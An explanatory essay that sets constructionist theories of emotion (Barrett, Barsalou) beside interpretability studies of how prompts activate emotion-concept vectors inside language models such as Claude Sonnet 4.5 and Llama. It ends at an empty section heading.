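# Prompted language models and the situated conceptualization of emotion

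## The constructionist claim and what a prompted language model does

In the psychology of emotion, constructionism is a family of theories on which emotions arise from ingredients that the brain also uses for much else, such as memory, attention and the sensing of the body. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett set out an influential version in *Solving the Emotion Paradox* (2006), the conceptual act model, now called the theory of constructed emotion. On her account, a situation activates a concept that the person has learned, such as fear. The brain uses the concept to categorize sensations from the body and the world as a case of fear, and the person is then afraid.

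Something similar seems to happen in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. When a model is given a scene and asked to speak for a person in it, emotion concepts that suit the scene become active inside the model, and researchers can measure them. But the model has no heartbeat or gut, so it lacks one of the ingredients on Barrett's list, sensations from inside the body.

Constructionists hold that fear and anger have no dedicated circuits, and that a racing heart becomes fear only through what the brain knows and how it applies that knowledge. The main rival view is that each emotion has its own circuit, which a suitable event triggers to produce a typical facial expression, bodily response and feeling.

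Barrett's case in 2006 rested largely on the failure to find a distinct signature for each emotion. Pooled studies of heart rate and other bodily responses distinguished pleasant from unpleasant states but did not reliably distinguish anger from sadness or fear, and recordings from facial muscles gave much the same result. Two pooled analyses of brain imaging found no consistent location for anger, sadness, disgust or happiness. Fear was associated with amygdala activity in about 60 per cent of the studies, but Barrett thought this might reflect the novelty of the pictures that experimenters use. She also granted that a behaviour such as freezing may depend on particular nuclei deep in the brain, but argued that freezing is not the same thing as fear.

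Failing to find dedicated emotion circuits is weak evidence that they do not exist, and Barrett herself acknowledged that better instruments may yet find them. The dispute remains open. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to reconcile the two theories by arguing that one mostly explains how emotions evolved and the other what causes them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected this attempt and called the theories irreconcilable. Any comparison with language models is therefore uncertain too. A system that activates and applies emotion concepts does part of what makes an emotion if constructionism is right, but has only knowledge about emotions if the dedicated-circuit view is right.

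### Concepts, sensations and categorization

A category is a class of things that people treat as equivalent, such as bees, the colour blue or fear. A concept is what a person has in memory about a category and uses to sort things into it. An instance of an emotion is one occurrence in one person at one time. Instances of a single category can differ a great deal. In *A psychological construction account of emotion regulation and dysregulation*, Barrett, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou mention the fear people feel when they declare a risky bet, notice the first signs of flu or flirt with an attractive stranger, and conclude that fear has no single script. On a given occasion, a situated conceptualization becomes active. This is the concept as it applies to that occasion, together with the setting, the action, the state of the body and the other people present. The term comes from Lawrence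 Barsalou, who also supplied the account of how a situation brings the right conceptualization to mind.

*Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* defines interoception as the brain's moment-to-moment modelling of the body's internal state. Core affect is the simple feeling that goes with that state. It has two dimensions, valence (feeling well or unwell) and arousal (feeling stirred up or quiet). Core affect is present throughout waking life and is not by itself about anything, so a person can feel bad and on edge without feeling bad about anything in particular.

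*Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) illustrates the difference between affect and emotion with a hiker who sees a brown object lying across the path. If her brain predicts a stick, she feels little. If it cannot identify the object, she feels alert and uneasy, which is affect without any particular emotion. If it predicts a snake, and she connects snakes with fear, she is afraid and prepares to keep away. A snake expert looking for specimens might instead be delighted. On West and colleagues' account, affect is necessary for an emotion but not sufficient.

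Categorization turns core affect into emotion. Barrett explains this by analogy with colour. Light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres has the same effect on any normal eye, yet an English speaker may see blue where a speaker of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, sees green, because they have learned to divide the spectrum differently. She argues that people likewise use the emotion concepts of their culture to divide the continuous flow of core affect. Categorizing a sensation settles what it is, what caused it and what to do about it, so it gives the feeling an object and prepares an action.

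Barrett, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou express the claim as a formula in which sensations from the world and the body (X) count as an emotion (Y) during a situated conceptualization (C). The key phrase is *count as*, because a faster heartbeat is not fear by itself. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes it as "merely physiological noise until the brain categorizes it". Although the formula is written as a sequence, Barrett expects concept and sensation to work on each other in parallel until they reach a single interpretation. *The theory of constructed emotion* (Barrett, 2017) recast the whole process as prediction, in which the brain's guess about a sensation can come before the sensation itself.

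### A closed door

Suppose a woman is waiting outside a closed door and her heart is racing. In one version, a panel behind the door is about to interview her for a job. In the other, the person behind the door is her sister, whom she has not seen for years.

On the constructionist account, the same heartbeat can be part of a different emotion in each scene. Outside the interview room, the woman's interview-specific concept of nervousness makes her racing heart into nerves about the panel, and she goes over her first answer again. Outside her sister's door, the same heartbeat may become joy, and she reaches for the handle. If the sisters parted badly, it may become dread instead. Barrett and her two co-authors suggest that whether a highly aroused state is fear, anger or excitement depends on a person's earlier experience of such sensations in different settings, and on the emotion words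 that came with them. Someone who has enjoyed every past interview might feel eager outside the interview room. A person who applied no emotion concept would only feel agitated.

What the woman attends to also affects her experience. She may experience the situation as threatening or promising if she is absorbed in the door and the voices behind it, but she is more likely to experience an emotion of her own if she is focused on her heartbeat.

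The example is simplified because it fixes the heartbeat before the concept gives it meaning. In a person, the concept also helps cause the sensation, because a situated conceptualization includes a prediction of what the body will need, and that prediction changes the body. A picture of a bee can slow the heart of a person who thinks of gardens and speed up the heart of a person who once had a bad sting. So the interview may be part of why the woman's heart is racing, and in real life the two doors would probably not produce identical heartbeats.

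### The same scenes as prompts

Suppose someone describes the first scene to a language model and asks it to speak as the woman. She is waiting outside a closed door, her heart is racing, and a panel on the other side is about to interview her for a job. The second prompt is the same except that the sister is behind the door instead of the panel.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's input sequence of tokens is its context, or prompt. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them. Part of the calculation in each layer, called attention, updates the numbers at one token using information from the tokens before it. The numbers at a given token and layer are the model's activations there. After the final layer, the model converts the activations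 at the last token into a score for every token it could produce next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again, producing the woman's speech one token at a time.

In such models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations are identical up to the word "racing", where the two prompts are still the same. The activations start to differ at the words that introduce the panel or the sister, and from there they can combine the racing heart with the reason for it. This matches the scene with the door fairly closely, because the description of the body is the same and the context determines what it will mean for the words that follow.

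A model can do this because of its training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, and adjust its internal settings whenever the prediction is poor. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains why emotion enters at this stage. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents the emotion will predict the text better. It can therefore learn that people get nervous before interviews without being explicitly taught.

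In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to produce the replies of a particular character, usually a helpful AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), instead compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part. The novelist is the safer comparison because a method actor has feelings and a body to draw on, and whether the model has anything similar is the question at issue.

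When the model is told to speak as the woman at the door, it produces her words instead of replying to her as the assistant. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes that they have an interview for their dream job the next day and keep imagining how it could go wrong. Just before the assistant's reply, the model's activations resembled its emotion vector for "nervous", a direction in the activations that corresponds to that concept, although the message never used the word. The nervous person in that test was the user and the speaker was the assistant, whereas a prompt to speak as the woman makes the nervous person the speaker.

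### Two questions, and a third to keep apart

Sofroniew and colleagues note that their model learned its emotion concepts from culture and language, which they find reminiscent in some respects of Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. They also note that the model has no heart rate, hormones or facial expressions.

When a prompt activates an emotion concept in a language model, the process might match what happens in a person in some ways and not in others. A full match would take more than the word "panel" calling up the right label. A person's concept comes to mind in a version suited to this door and this panel, with an action to go with it, and on Barrett's account it partly re-creates how earlier occasions felt in the body.

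A prompted language model has no bodily sensation to categorize. The prompt does mention a racing heart, but the model receives this as tokens, just as it receives the door. Half of X is therefore absent if the formula is read strictly, although this does not quite settle whether the formula can apply to the model. Barrett, Wilson-Mendenhall and Barsalou write that feeling does not require actual changes in the viscera, provided that the brain contains some representation of them. A language model may well contain a representation of a racing heart, though it learned that representation from descriptions and has no heart for it to track. Whether such a representation could serve any of the same functions depends on what bodily input contributes to the process.

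Both of these questions are separate from whether language models are conscious. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, distinguishes what a state feels like, what it causes, and how it relates to other states, which people often confuse. Each calls for its own evidence. If an experimenter alters the activations for nervousness and the woman's speech changes, that is evidence about causes, but it leaves open whether anything feels nervous. Sofroniew and colleagues state that they do not address subjective experience. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, disputes the likeness on grounds that do not depend on whether Claude feels anything, arguing that the representations in Claude change its output but do not reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation as an emotion does in an animal.

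The separation is less clear for humans. Barrett wrote in 2006 that emotions exist "only as experiences", so for her the process ends in something felt. No measurement of a model's activations or output can show that it feels anything. Researchers can still compare the earlier steps, in which a situation activates a concept and that concept is applied to whatever input is present, without settling whether the model has experiences.

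## How a situation activates an emotion concept in a person

The cognitive psychologist Barsalou uses a general theory of concepts, including those for hammers and chairs, to explain how a situation brings an emotion concept to mind. He argues that when people think about a thing, they reuse the brain systems that were active when they dealt with it, and he calls this general approach grounded cognition. He opposes the traditional view that the mind translates sensory input into abstract symbols and thinks with those.

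### From stored experience to a completed pattern

When someone uses a hammer, separate brain areas process its shape, the arm's movement, the path of the swing and the look of the hammer in motion. These areas become associated because they are active together. In *Situated Conceptualization*, Barsalou identifies the concept of a hammer with the network that builds up over many such occasions. When the person later sees a hammer, or only hears the word, part of the network becomes active again and roughly re-creates the brain's state during those earlier occasions. Barsalou calls this a simulation. It can be incomplete or distorted. Most of it stays unconscious, and people experience the conscious part as mental imagery.

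People always encounter a thing in some setting, and the brain processes the setting too. While a person sits reading in a café, different brain systems track the room, the objects on the table, the other people, and the reader's actions and bodily feelings. Each system categorizes its own part of the scene, and knowledge of events such as serving a meal ties the parts together. The combined interpretation is the situated conceptualization, and a trace of it remains in memory. Barsalou therefore uses the term both for the interpretation of a present situation and for the record of a past one.

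Later, the person encounters part of the earlier scene again. Any element can act as a cue, such as the café itself, a smell or a face. Stored conceptualizations that share something with the cue compete, and the one that fits best becomes active. A conceptualization is more likely to win if the person has used it often and if it closely resembles the present situation. Barsalou calls this process Bayesian, meaning that past frequency acts as a prior expectation, which current evidence then strengthens or weakens.

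The next step is pattern completion. The active record contains more than the person has perceived so far, and the brain infers that the rest is likely to follow. Someone who walks into the café where they usually have lunch starts to anticipate the meal before seeing a menu. The brain simulates the meal in its systems for taste, movement and bodily feeling, so anticipation can have physical effects, such as salivating at the sight of chocolate cake. A customer who remembers bad food and slow service in that café will expect the same again.

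Barsalou himself writes that much indirect evidence fits the theory, but that little evidence bears directly on how people construct situated conceptualizations, store them or use them to complete a pattern.

### Concepts without fixed definitions

Barsalou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, treats a concept as a capacity to generate any number of conceptualizations, each for a particular occasion, whereas many theories assume it is something fixed, such as a definition or a typical example. Thinking of a chair on an aeroplane, for instance, brings to mind how the seat works and what sitting in it feels like, and these expectations are quite different for a chair on a ski lift. No single description of chairs would supply both sets of expectations.

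Barsalou leaves open how the brain stores the material. It might keep a separate record of each occasion, extract a general outline from similar occasions, or superimpose all the occasions on one network, whose connections reflect their combined effect. He favours accounts that preserve the details of particular occasions, because experiments show that people use such details when they categorize things.

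Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues (2011), including Barrett and Barsalou, applied the theory to emotion in *Grounding emotion in situated conceptualization*. They distinguished concepts like *chair*, which refer to one part of a scene, from concepts like *convince*, which take in a whole scene with a speaker, a listener, an idea and a possible change of mind. They argued that emotion concepts are of the second type. *Fear* covers a setting, the people in it, what they do, how the body feels and what the frightened person thinks may happen.

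They also argued that the very different cases of fear have only a family resemblance, meaning that each case is like some of the others but no single property is common to all of them. Researchers could also look for such variation in a language model.

Because situations seldom repeat exactly, a stored conceptualization must usually be adapted. Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues describe someone who has to give an important presentation at work but has not prepared. A memory of a similar situation may become active, leading the brain to classify the present one as fear. The brain then adds details of the present situation and anything else from memory that helps make sense of it. This produces a new conceptualization, which is also stored.

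On this account, the new conceptualization can shift core affect, tense the muscles, prepare an action and change how things look or sound, all within milliseconds. As the unprepared speaker stumbles on, their attention may fix on the supervisor, whose face seems to show intense disappointment. Fear takes a different course in a runner lost in the woods at night, who may freeze at first, then become highly aroused and search for the route while ordinary forest noises begin to sound threatening.

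The woman outside the interview room might have stored conceptualizations of two earlier interviews and an oral exam. They include waiting areas, strangers about to judge her, the answers she had prepared and the feeling in her stomach. The door and the voices behind it match these conceptualizations well, so one becomes active and supplies what she has not yet perceived, such as a row of faces, an awkward first question and a dry mouth. That is why she goes over her answer again. Because she has never met this panel, her brain has to adapt the conceptualization to what she knows about this job.

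Suppose a woman is standing at her sister's door with her heart racing. The door and the racing heart alone would be poor cues, since they fit too many past occasions. Knowing who is inside narrows the choice to reunions, or to quarrels if the sisters parted badly. If a memory of a reunion is activated, she expects an embrace and reaches for the handle.

### An experiment on fear and anger

Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues tested the theory with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate where the brain is active. They predicted that the same emotion would produce different activity after different situations, and that this activity would come from systems that serve many mental functions, with no circuit reserved for fear or anger.

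They wrote 66 short scenes, half about physical danger and half about social evaluation, and set six aside for practice. The supplement to *Grounding Emotion in Situated Conceptualization* contains the templates. Each full scene had six sentences, all addressed to the listener as "you". In the physical-danger scenes, the sentences described, in order:

1. the setting and what the listener was doing there
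2. a visual detail of the setting
3. an action by the listener
4. the consequence of that action
5. the listener's response
6. a sensation on the surface of the body

In one of these scenes, the listener is driving home after a night of drinking, on a road that seems to go on forever. Their eyes close for a moment, the car starts to skid, they jerk awake, and the steering wheel slips.

The social-evaluation scenes followed the same plan, except that the detail of the setting was something heard, the response came from another person, and the last sentence described a sensation inside the body. In one scene, the listener defends an unpopular opinion at a dinner party. An uncomfortable silence follows, the friends look down at their plates, and the listener's chest tightens.

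The researchers designed every scene so that a listener could plausibly feel either fear or anger. In the danger scenes, the listener was alone and to blame, and could fear injury or feel angry at themselves. In the social scenes, someone else had put the listener in a difficult position, and the listener could fear being judged or feel angry at that person.

Twenty people aged 20 to 33 from the Emory University community took part, ten of them women. The researchers dropped six more because of faulty audio equipment or too much head movement. One or two days before the scan, the participants spent about two hours listening to the scenes and trying to immerse themselves in them. They rated how familiar each situation was and reported whether they had ever been in one like it. They then heard a two-sentence core version of each scene and practised recalling the full version from it, rating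 how vividly they saw, heard, felt and thought what it described. Just before the scan, they heard the full scenes again and rated their sense of "being there".

In the scanner, with their eyes closed, participants heard a core scene and then one of four words: *anger*, *fear*, *observe* or *plan*. They pressed one of three buttons to indicate how easily they could have that experience in that scene. *Observe* and *plan* served as comparisons because neither is an emotion. Each of the 60 scenes appeared once with each word, which made 240 trials. In another 120 trials, a scene came with no word after it, and participants could not predict when this would happen. The researchers used these trials to separate the brain activity caused by the scene from the activity that followed the word.

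They then counted the voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, that were active after each word. For each combination of word and scene, the table gives the share of active voxels that were active after only one of the two types of scene.

| Word | After physical danger | After social evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| *Fear* | 53% | 40% |
| *Anger* | 32% | 27% |
| *Plan* | 21% | 12% |
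| *Observe* | 11% | 17% |

Fear varied most with the situation. After the danger scenes, *fear* activated regions associated with movement, large-scale space, hearing and bodily sensations. After the social scenes, it activated regions associated with judging oneself and others, knowledge about people, and self-control. In both cases, it also activated areas at the front of the brain that people use to think about minds and plan actions. The word *plan* activated most of the same areas.

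No region responded more to *fear* than to any of the other three words. *Anger* produced the strongest response in one area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, but *fear* and *plan* activated that area too.

Part of the difference between the two fears came from the scenes themselves. Of the 53 per cent after danger scenes, 17 points came from regions that responded to danger scenes whichever word followed. Another 35 points came from regions where the effect of the word depended on the scene, which is better evidence that the concept itself adapted. For fear after social scenes, such regions contributed only 14 of the 40 points. The figures also depend on the statistical threshold for calling a voxel active and on the choice of two very different types of scene. Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues suspected that fear varied more than anger partly because their scenes differed more in what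 there was to fear than in what there was to be angry about.

Another problem is that participants found fear easier to feel after danger scenes and anger easier to feel after social ones. On a scale from 1 (not easy) to 3 (very easy), fear averaged 2.74 after danger scenes and 1.94 after social ones, while anger averaged 1.71 and 2.57. Some of the differences in brain activity might therefore reflect how well people managed to feel the emotion rather than two forms of it. Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues found, however, that activity in nearly all the relevant regions did not vary with the ratings. That makes the explanation less likely, although a three-point scale is a crude measure of how much fear someone felt.

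When participants heard the word, a brain region that processes scenes responded more after danger scenes than after social ones. It had shown no such difference while they were listening to the scenes. The brain seems to have drawn on further knowledge about the situation when it applied the concept, rather than just adding the concept's activity to the scene's.

Someone who believes in dedicated emotion circuits could object that nobody in the scanner was in danger, and that a fear circuit need not respond to a description of a car skid. The experiment cannot rule this out. It supports the claim that people conceptualize fear differently in different situations, but it is weaker evidence about how they respond when a car actually skids.

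### Described scenes and real bodies

Participants heard a few sentences describing a situation they were not in, and the words alone had to call up an emotion that suited it. This makes the experiment the closest human counterpart to prompting a language model.

The experimenters supplied the emotion word, whereas the prompt about the closed door does not mention nervousness. The study shows how a named concept adapts to a scene, but it does not test whether the scene alone would have activated that concept. Barsalou expects that it would, because he thinks readers complete patterns too. When people read about someone pounding a nail into a wall, they picture the nail as horizontal, and when a place is mentioned, they think of the people and events that belong there.

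The participants also had bodily experience to draw on. Many may have been through something like the dinner party, and on Barsalou's account their memories of it would include how their chests felt. They were also in some state of core affect throughout the scan, and their brains were receiving signals from the heart and gut. If the word *fear* made a participant's heart beat faster, those signals would have changed too. Whether this happened is unknown, because Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues reported no measurements of heart rate or skin conductance. They did mention that one participant became anxious during the scan, and they discarded a run of that person's data as a precaution.

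Barsalou distinguishes real events from imagined ones by whether they produce sensory input. Biting into a cake produces a taste that imagining it does not, which may be how people tell the difference. By this standard the participants were imagining, since they felt no steering wheel slip in their hands, but they still got feedback from their own bodies. A concept learned from text alone comes with neither remembered sensations nor current feedback from a body.

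The researchers did find signs of bodily processing. The posterior insula, a region that helps to represent the state of the body, was more active for fear and anger after danger scenes than after social scenes. They had predicted this, reasoning that people monitor their bodies more closely when they expect physical harm. The result is a little odd, though, because the full versions of the social scenes, not the danger scenes, ended with a sensation inside the body. The region also responded to *observe* and *plan* after both types of scene, so its activity was not specific to emotion.

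### Whether the reactivation does any work

The main objection to Barsalou's theory is that the sensory and motor activity that occurs when people use a concept may not be part of the concept. Mahon and Caramazza (2008) argued in *A Critical Look at the Embodied Cognition Hypothesis and a New Proposal* that this activity may only accompany conceptual processing. The concept of a hammer, for example, could be an abstract representation from which activity spreads to the areas that control the arm. The person would then understand the word first and simulate the swing as a by-product. Brain imaging cannot easily separate these possibilities because both predict activity in the same places. Caramazza (2014) noted that researchers still disagreed about whether the findings supported embodied theories or were just as compatible with traditional ones.

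The objection applies to the 2011 experiment too. When the word *fear* followed a danger scene, the activity in regions for movement and bodily sensation may have been part of the participant's concept of fear, or the concept may have caused that activity. The experiment recorded brain activity without interfering with it, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

Barsalou replies by citing a growing number of studies of brain damage and brain stimulation as evidence that simulations affect how people think. If simulations were only a by-product, damaging or stimulating the systems that produce them should make no difference to people's thinking. He also complains that theories based on abstract symbols explain very little about what a concept such as *truth* contains.

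This evidence makes it harder to dismiss simulation as a by-product, but it does not fully answer Mahon and Caramazza, because a region can help with a task without being part of the concept that the task requires. Barsalou accepts that the function of these activations is unclear and that abstract symbols and representations of language may work alongside them. He also does not claim to know whether the association areas, which combine information from several senses, hold usable knowledge of their own or only trigger simulations elsewhere.

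The dispute may matter less for Barrett's theory of emotion than for Barsalou's theory of concepts. Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues thought it mattered a great deal, arguing that a theory based on abstract symbols can only describe an emotion, while a theory in which concepts consist partly of bodily and perceptual simulations can explain how a concept produces one. But an abstract concept that reliably changed the heartbeat and prepared the muscles would also help produce an emotion. The constructionist account requires emotion concepts to affect the body, and in a person they could do so whether or not they include bodily simulation.

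## How a prompt activates an emotion concept in a language model

Researchers with access to a language model can read every number it computes, whereas brain scanners give only a blurred picture of what happens when someone thinks of fear. But the numbers are hard to interpret, because nothing in the model labels a pattern of activations as fear or nervousness. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had to find the pattern for each emotion concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before they could test whether a prompt activates that concept.

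### Finding the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of 171 emotion words, including *afraid*, *proud*, *droopy* and *smug*. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence or an athlete who has to switch positions. That makes 205,200 stories. In each story a character feels the emotion, but the researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or any direct synonym. It had to convey the emotion through the character's behaviour, speech, thoughts and physical sensations, and through the setting.

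One of the stories for *nervous* resembles the scene with the closed door. The narrator paces outside a coach's office, waiting to hear about a place on the team, with sweaty palms and a hammering heart. The vectors were derived from descriptions of bodily reactions like these as well as descriptions of situations.

The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. Within a story, they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion might not be clear before then. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives one long list of numbers, mₑ, for emotion e. From this they subtracted m, the average across all the emotions:

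uₑ = mₑ − m

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in the same model's style. It should also remove most of the effect of topic, because the stories for every emotion use the same 100 topics.

Some of the remaining differences still had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce them, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help and neither shows any feeling. They applied principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which data vary most, and kept enough directions pₖ to explain half of the variation in this neutral text. They then removed the part of uₑ that lay along those directions:

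vₑ = uₑ − Σₖ (uₑ · pₖ) pₖ

The product uₑ · pₖ measures how far uₑ extends along pₖ. The result of this last step, vₑ, is the emotion vector. The step made the measurements less noisy, but the main findings hold without it.

The researchers compare vₑ with the activations at a given token to see how active a concept is in a new prompt. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

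The method's weak point is that a language model wrote the stories. The vector for *nervous* captures nervousness as Claude writes it, possibly including Claude's stock phrases. Sofroniew and colleagues checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions but gave no figures. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of the same size from the same instructions. Hollowell, the only grader, read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none named it. The stories seem to follow the instructions, but that does not make them a fair sample of how people describe emotions.

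### Situations that do not name the emotion

The vectors came from stories, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether they also responded to other text. They ran the model on a large collection of other documents and conversations, and each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also calculated which next tokens each vector would favour. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

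A more demanding test used twelve messages that describe a situation without naming the emotion. They include the one about the interview for a dream job, one from a user who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice, and others about the death of a dog after fourteen years and a daughter's first steps. The matching vector was generally active just before the assistant's reply, even though the model, unlike the participants in the brain-imaging study by Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues, was given no emotion word.

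The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including one from a user who said someone was breaking into their home. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's tendency to reply with sympathy. The activations at that point thus reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

The vectors also form a map that resembles human judgements, with similar emotions close together and valence and arousal as the main axes. A model can have a good map of emotion words and still fail to connect a situation with the right emotion, so this resemblance is limited evidence that it makes those connections. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the map and expected a much simpler model of word meanings to produce something similar. Hollowell confirmed that much of the map needs no context. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the main axis already correlated with human ratings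 of valence at 0.48 before the first layer, when the numbers for each token do not yet depend on its neighbours. Two-thirds of the way through the layers, the correlation was 0.72.

Hollowell also looked at where in a document each vector was most active. For at least 52 per cent of the vectors, the peak fell on a token that expresses no concept of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. The token where a vector peaks is therefore a poor guide to what the vector represents. The activation tends to spread over an emotional stretch of text.

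### Following context through the layers

Sofroniew and colleagues then used pairs of nearly identical prompts to find the layer at which context begins to matter. In one pair, a user writes that they have just taken some Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol), feel great, are no longer in pain and would like help getting more Tylenol. The dose is 1000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8000 mg in the other. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, and the difference was greatest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

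The user sounds delighted in both versions, so the mood of the words alone cannot explain the vector's activity. The model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug. It could not have done this at the digit, because the word "Tylenol" comes later. In a similar test, Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in steps and found that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

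Another pair of prompts more closely resembles the scene with the two doors. A user says they have been married for ten years and that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions then say that the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow with their closest friends and live music. At the word "hard" or "good", the versions differed most in the early layers. Over the sentence about the party, the early layers hardly differed, but the "happy" vector was still more active in the late layers when the marriage was going well. This difference was largest at the word "throwing", became small over the rest of the sentence, and was pronounced again at the colon before the reply. The sentence before the party description thus changed how the late layers responded to the same words, just as a racing heart can be part of nervousness or joy.

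The researchers also compared prompts in which users said they were feeling an emotion with prompts in which they said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers responded in much the same way to both. By the late layers, the vector's activation was close to zero for the negated prompts but still strong for the others. At the word "now", which ended the statement, even the early layers distinguished the two. At the colon before the reply, only the later layers did.

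From these tests, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that early layers mostly represent the emotional connotations of words, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to what comes next. They call the early-to-middle representations "sensory" and the middle-to-late ones "action" representations. The evidence for these names is only that the vectors follow the input in some layers and the coming output in others. It does not show that the model perceives and then acts as an animal does.

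The clearest sign that the model prepares for its output is in its activations at the colon just before the reply. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended, and the assistant answers with concern. The researchers let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the activations of the emotion vectors over those tokens. Activations at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activations at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message.

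The colon is the same in every prompt and has no emotional meaning of its own, so any emotion the vectors measure there must come from the context. However, the researchers used only eight messages and chose them so that the user's emotion would be a poor guide to the reply. The gap between the two correlations would probably be smaller in ordinary conversations, where a user and an assistant often share a mood. In the prompt about the closed door, the equivalent of the colon is the token just before the woman's first word.

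### How the information gets there

If the emotion at the last token comes from earlier words, some part of the model has to bring it there. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) traced this process in ten models from several developers. They used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events, in which people had reported what they felt and rated how they had judged the event. The models had to name the emotion. The researchers analysed only the cases in which the model and the person agreed, so their results explain the models' successes but provide little evidence about how they fail.

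Their most detailed results come from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta with 16 layers. They trained a simple classifier to read the emotion from the activations at the last token, and its accuracy stopped improving noticeably after layer 10. They then took the output of the attention step while the model was processing one description and inserted it while the model was processing another with a different emotion. This often changed the model's answer to the emotion of the first description when done around layers 9 to 11, but not in early or final layers. Layer 9 was also the first at which attention from the last token went to the emotionally important words. Attention in the middle layers therefore seems to collect the emotional information from the text, and the layers after that add little.

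Tak and colleagues also tested an idea from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. They used the ratings to find a direction in the activations for each kind of evaluation. Strengthening the direction for another person's responsibility at layer 9 made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made "guilt" more common. Strengthening the direction for pleasantness led to more answers of "joy" and "pride". The same changes had no effect in late layers and gave psychologically implausible results in early ones.

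One would expect this if the model first works out who did what and then arrives at an emotion. Tak and colleagues caution, however, that the evaluations may only be correlated with the emotions in the model, or that the emotions may influence the evaluations instead. The result does not favour appraisal theory over constructionism, because a constructionist can say that having someone to blame is part of the concept of anger.

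In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3.2 3B expresses emotions, which is a different task from naming them. They had another model write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, without using emotion words. Llama then had to respond to each of the 480 events in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. The instruction named the emotion ("Always reply in anger"), even when the event was a successful product launch. Like the brain-imaging study, this experiment therefore doesn't show whether the situation alone would have activated the concept.

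At the last token before the reply, the activations for the six emotions began to separate at layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger lay close to disgust and sadness close to fear. Wang and colleagues then searched each layer for the attention heads and neurons that pushed the activations towards a given emotion. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out attention, and neurons are units in the other main component of a layer. Switching off just two to four top-ranked neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion's strength in the activations. Switching off many more made little further difference, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

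That test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose neurons that push in the same direction they used to measure the loss. The reverse experiment is more convincing. They removed the instruction, strengthened a selected set of neurons and heads for each emotion, and found that 99.65 per cent of replies to new events expressed the intended emotion, according to an AI judge whose verdicts they checked by hand. Telling the model which emotion to use had worked in almost 99 per cent of cases. The gain is small, but the result shows that activity in these neurons and heads is enough to produce emotional language without an instruction.

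The neurons for different emotions hardly overlapped, whereas the attention heads overlapped considerably. Separate neurons for anger and fear don't necessarily contradict constructionism, though they may look like the dedicated emotion circuits that constructionists deny exist in the brain. Constructionists think that people have different concepts of anger and fear, so they would expect some difference in the mechanisms that represent them. They deny that an event can trigger anger without any concept of it, but Wang and colleagues found their neurons by giving the model the concept's name.

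### Other models

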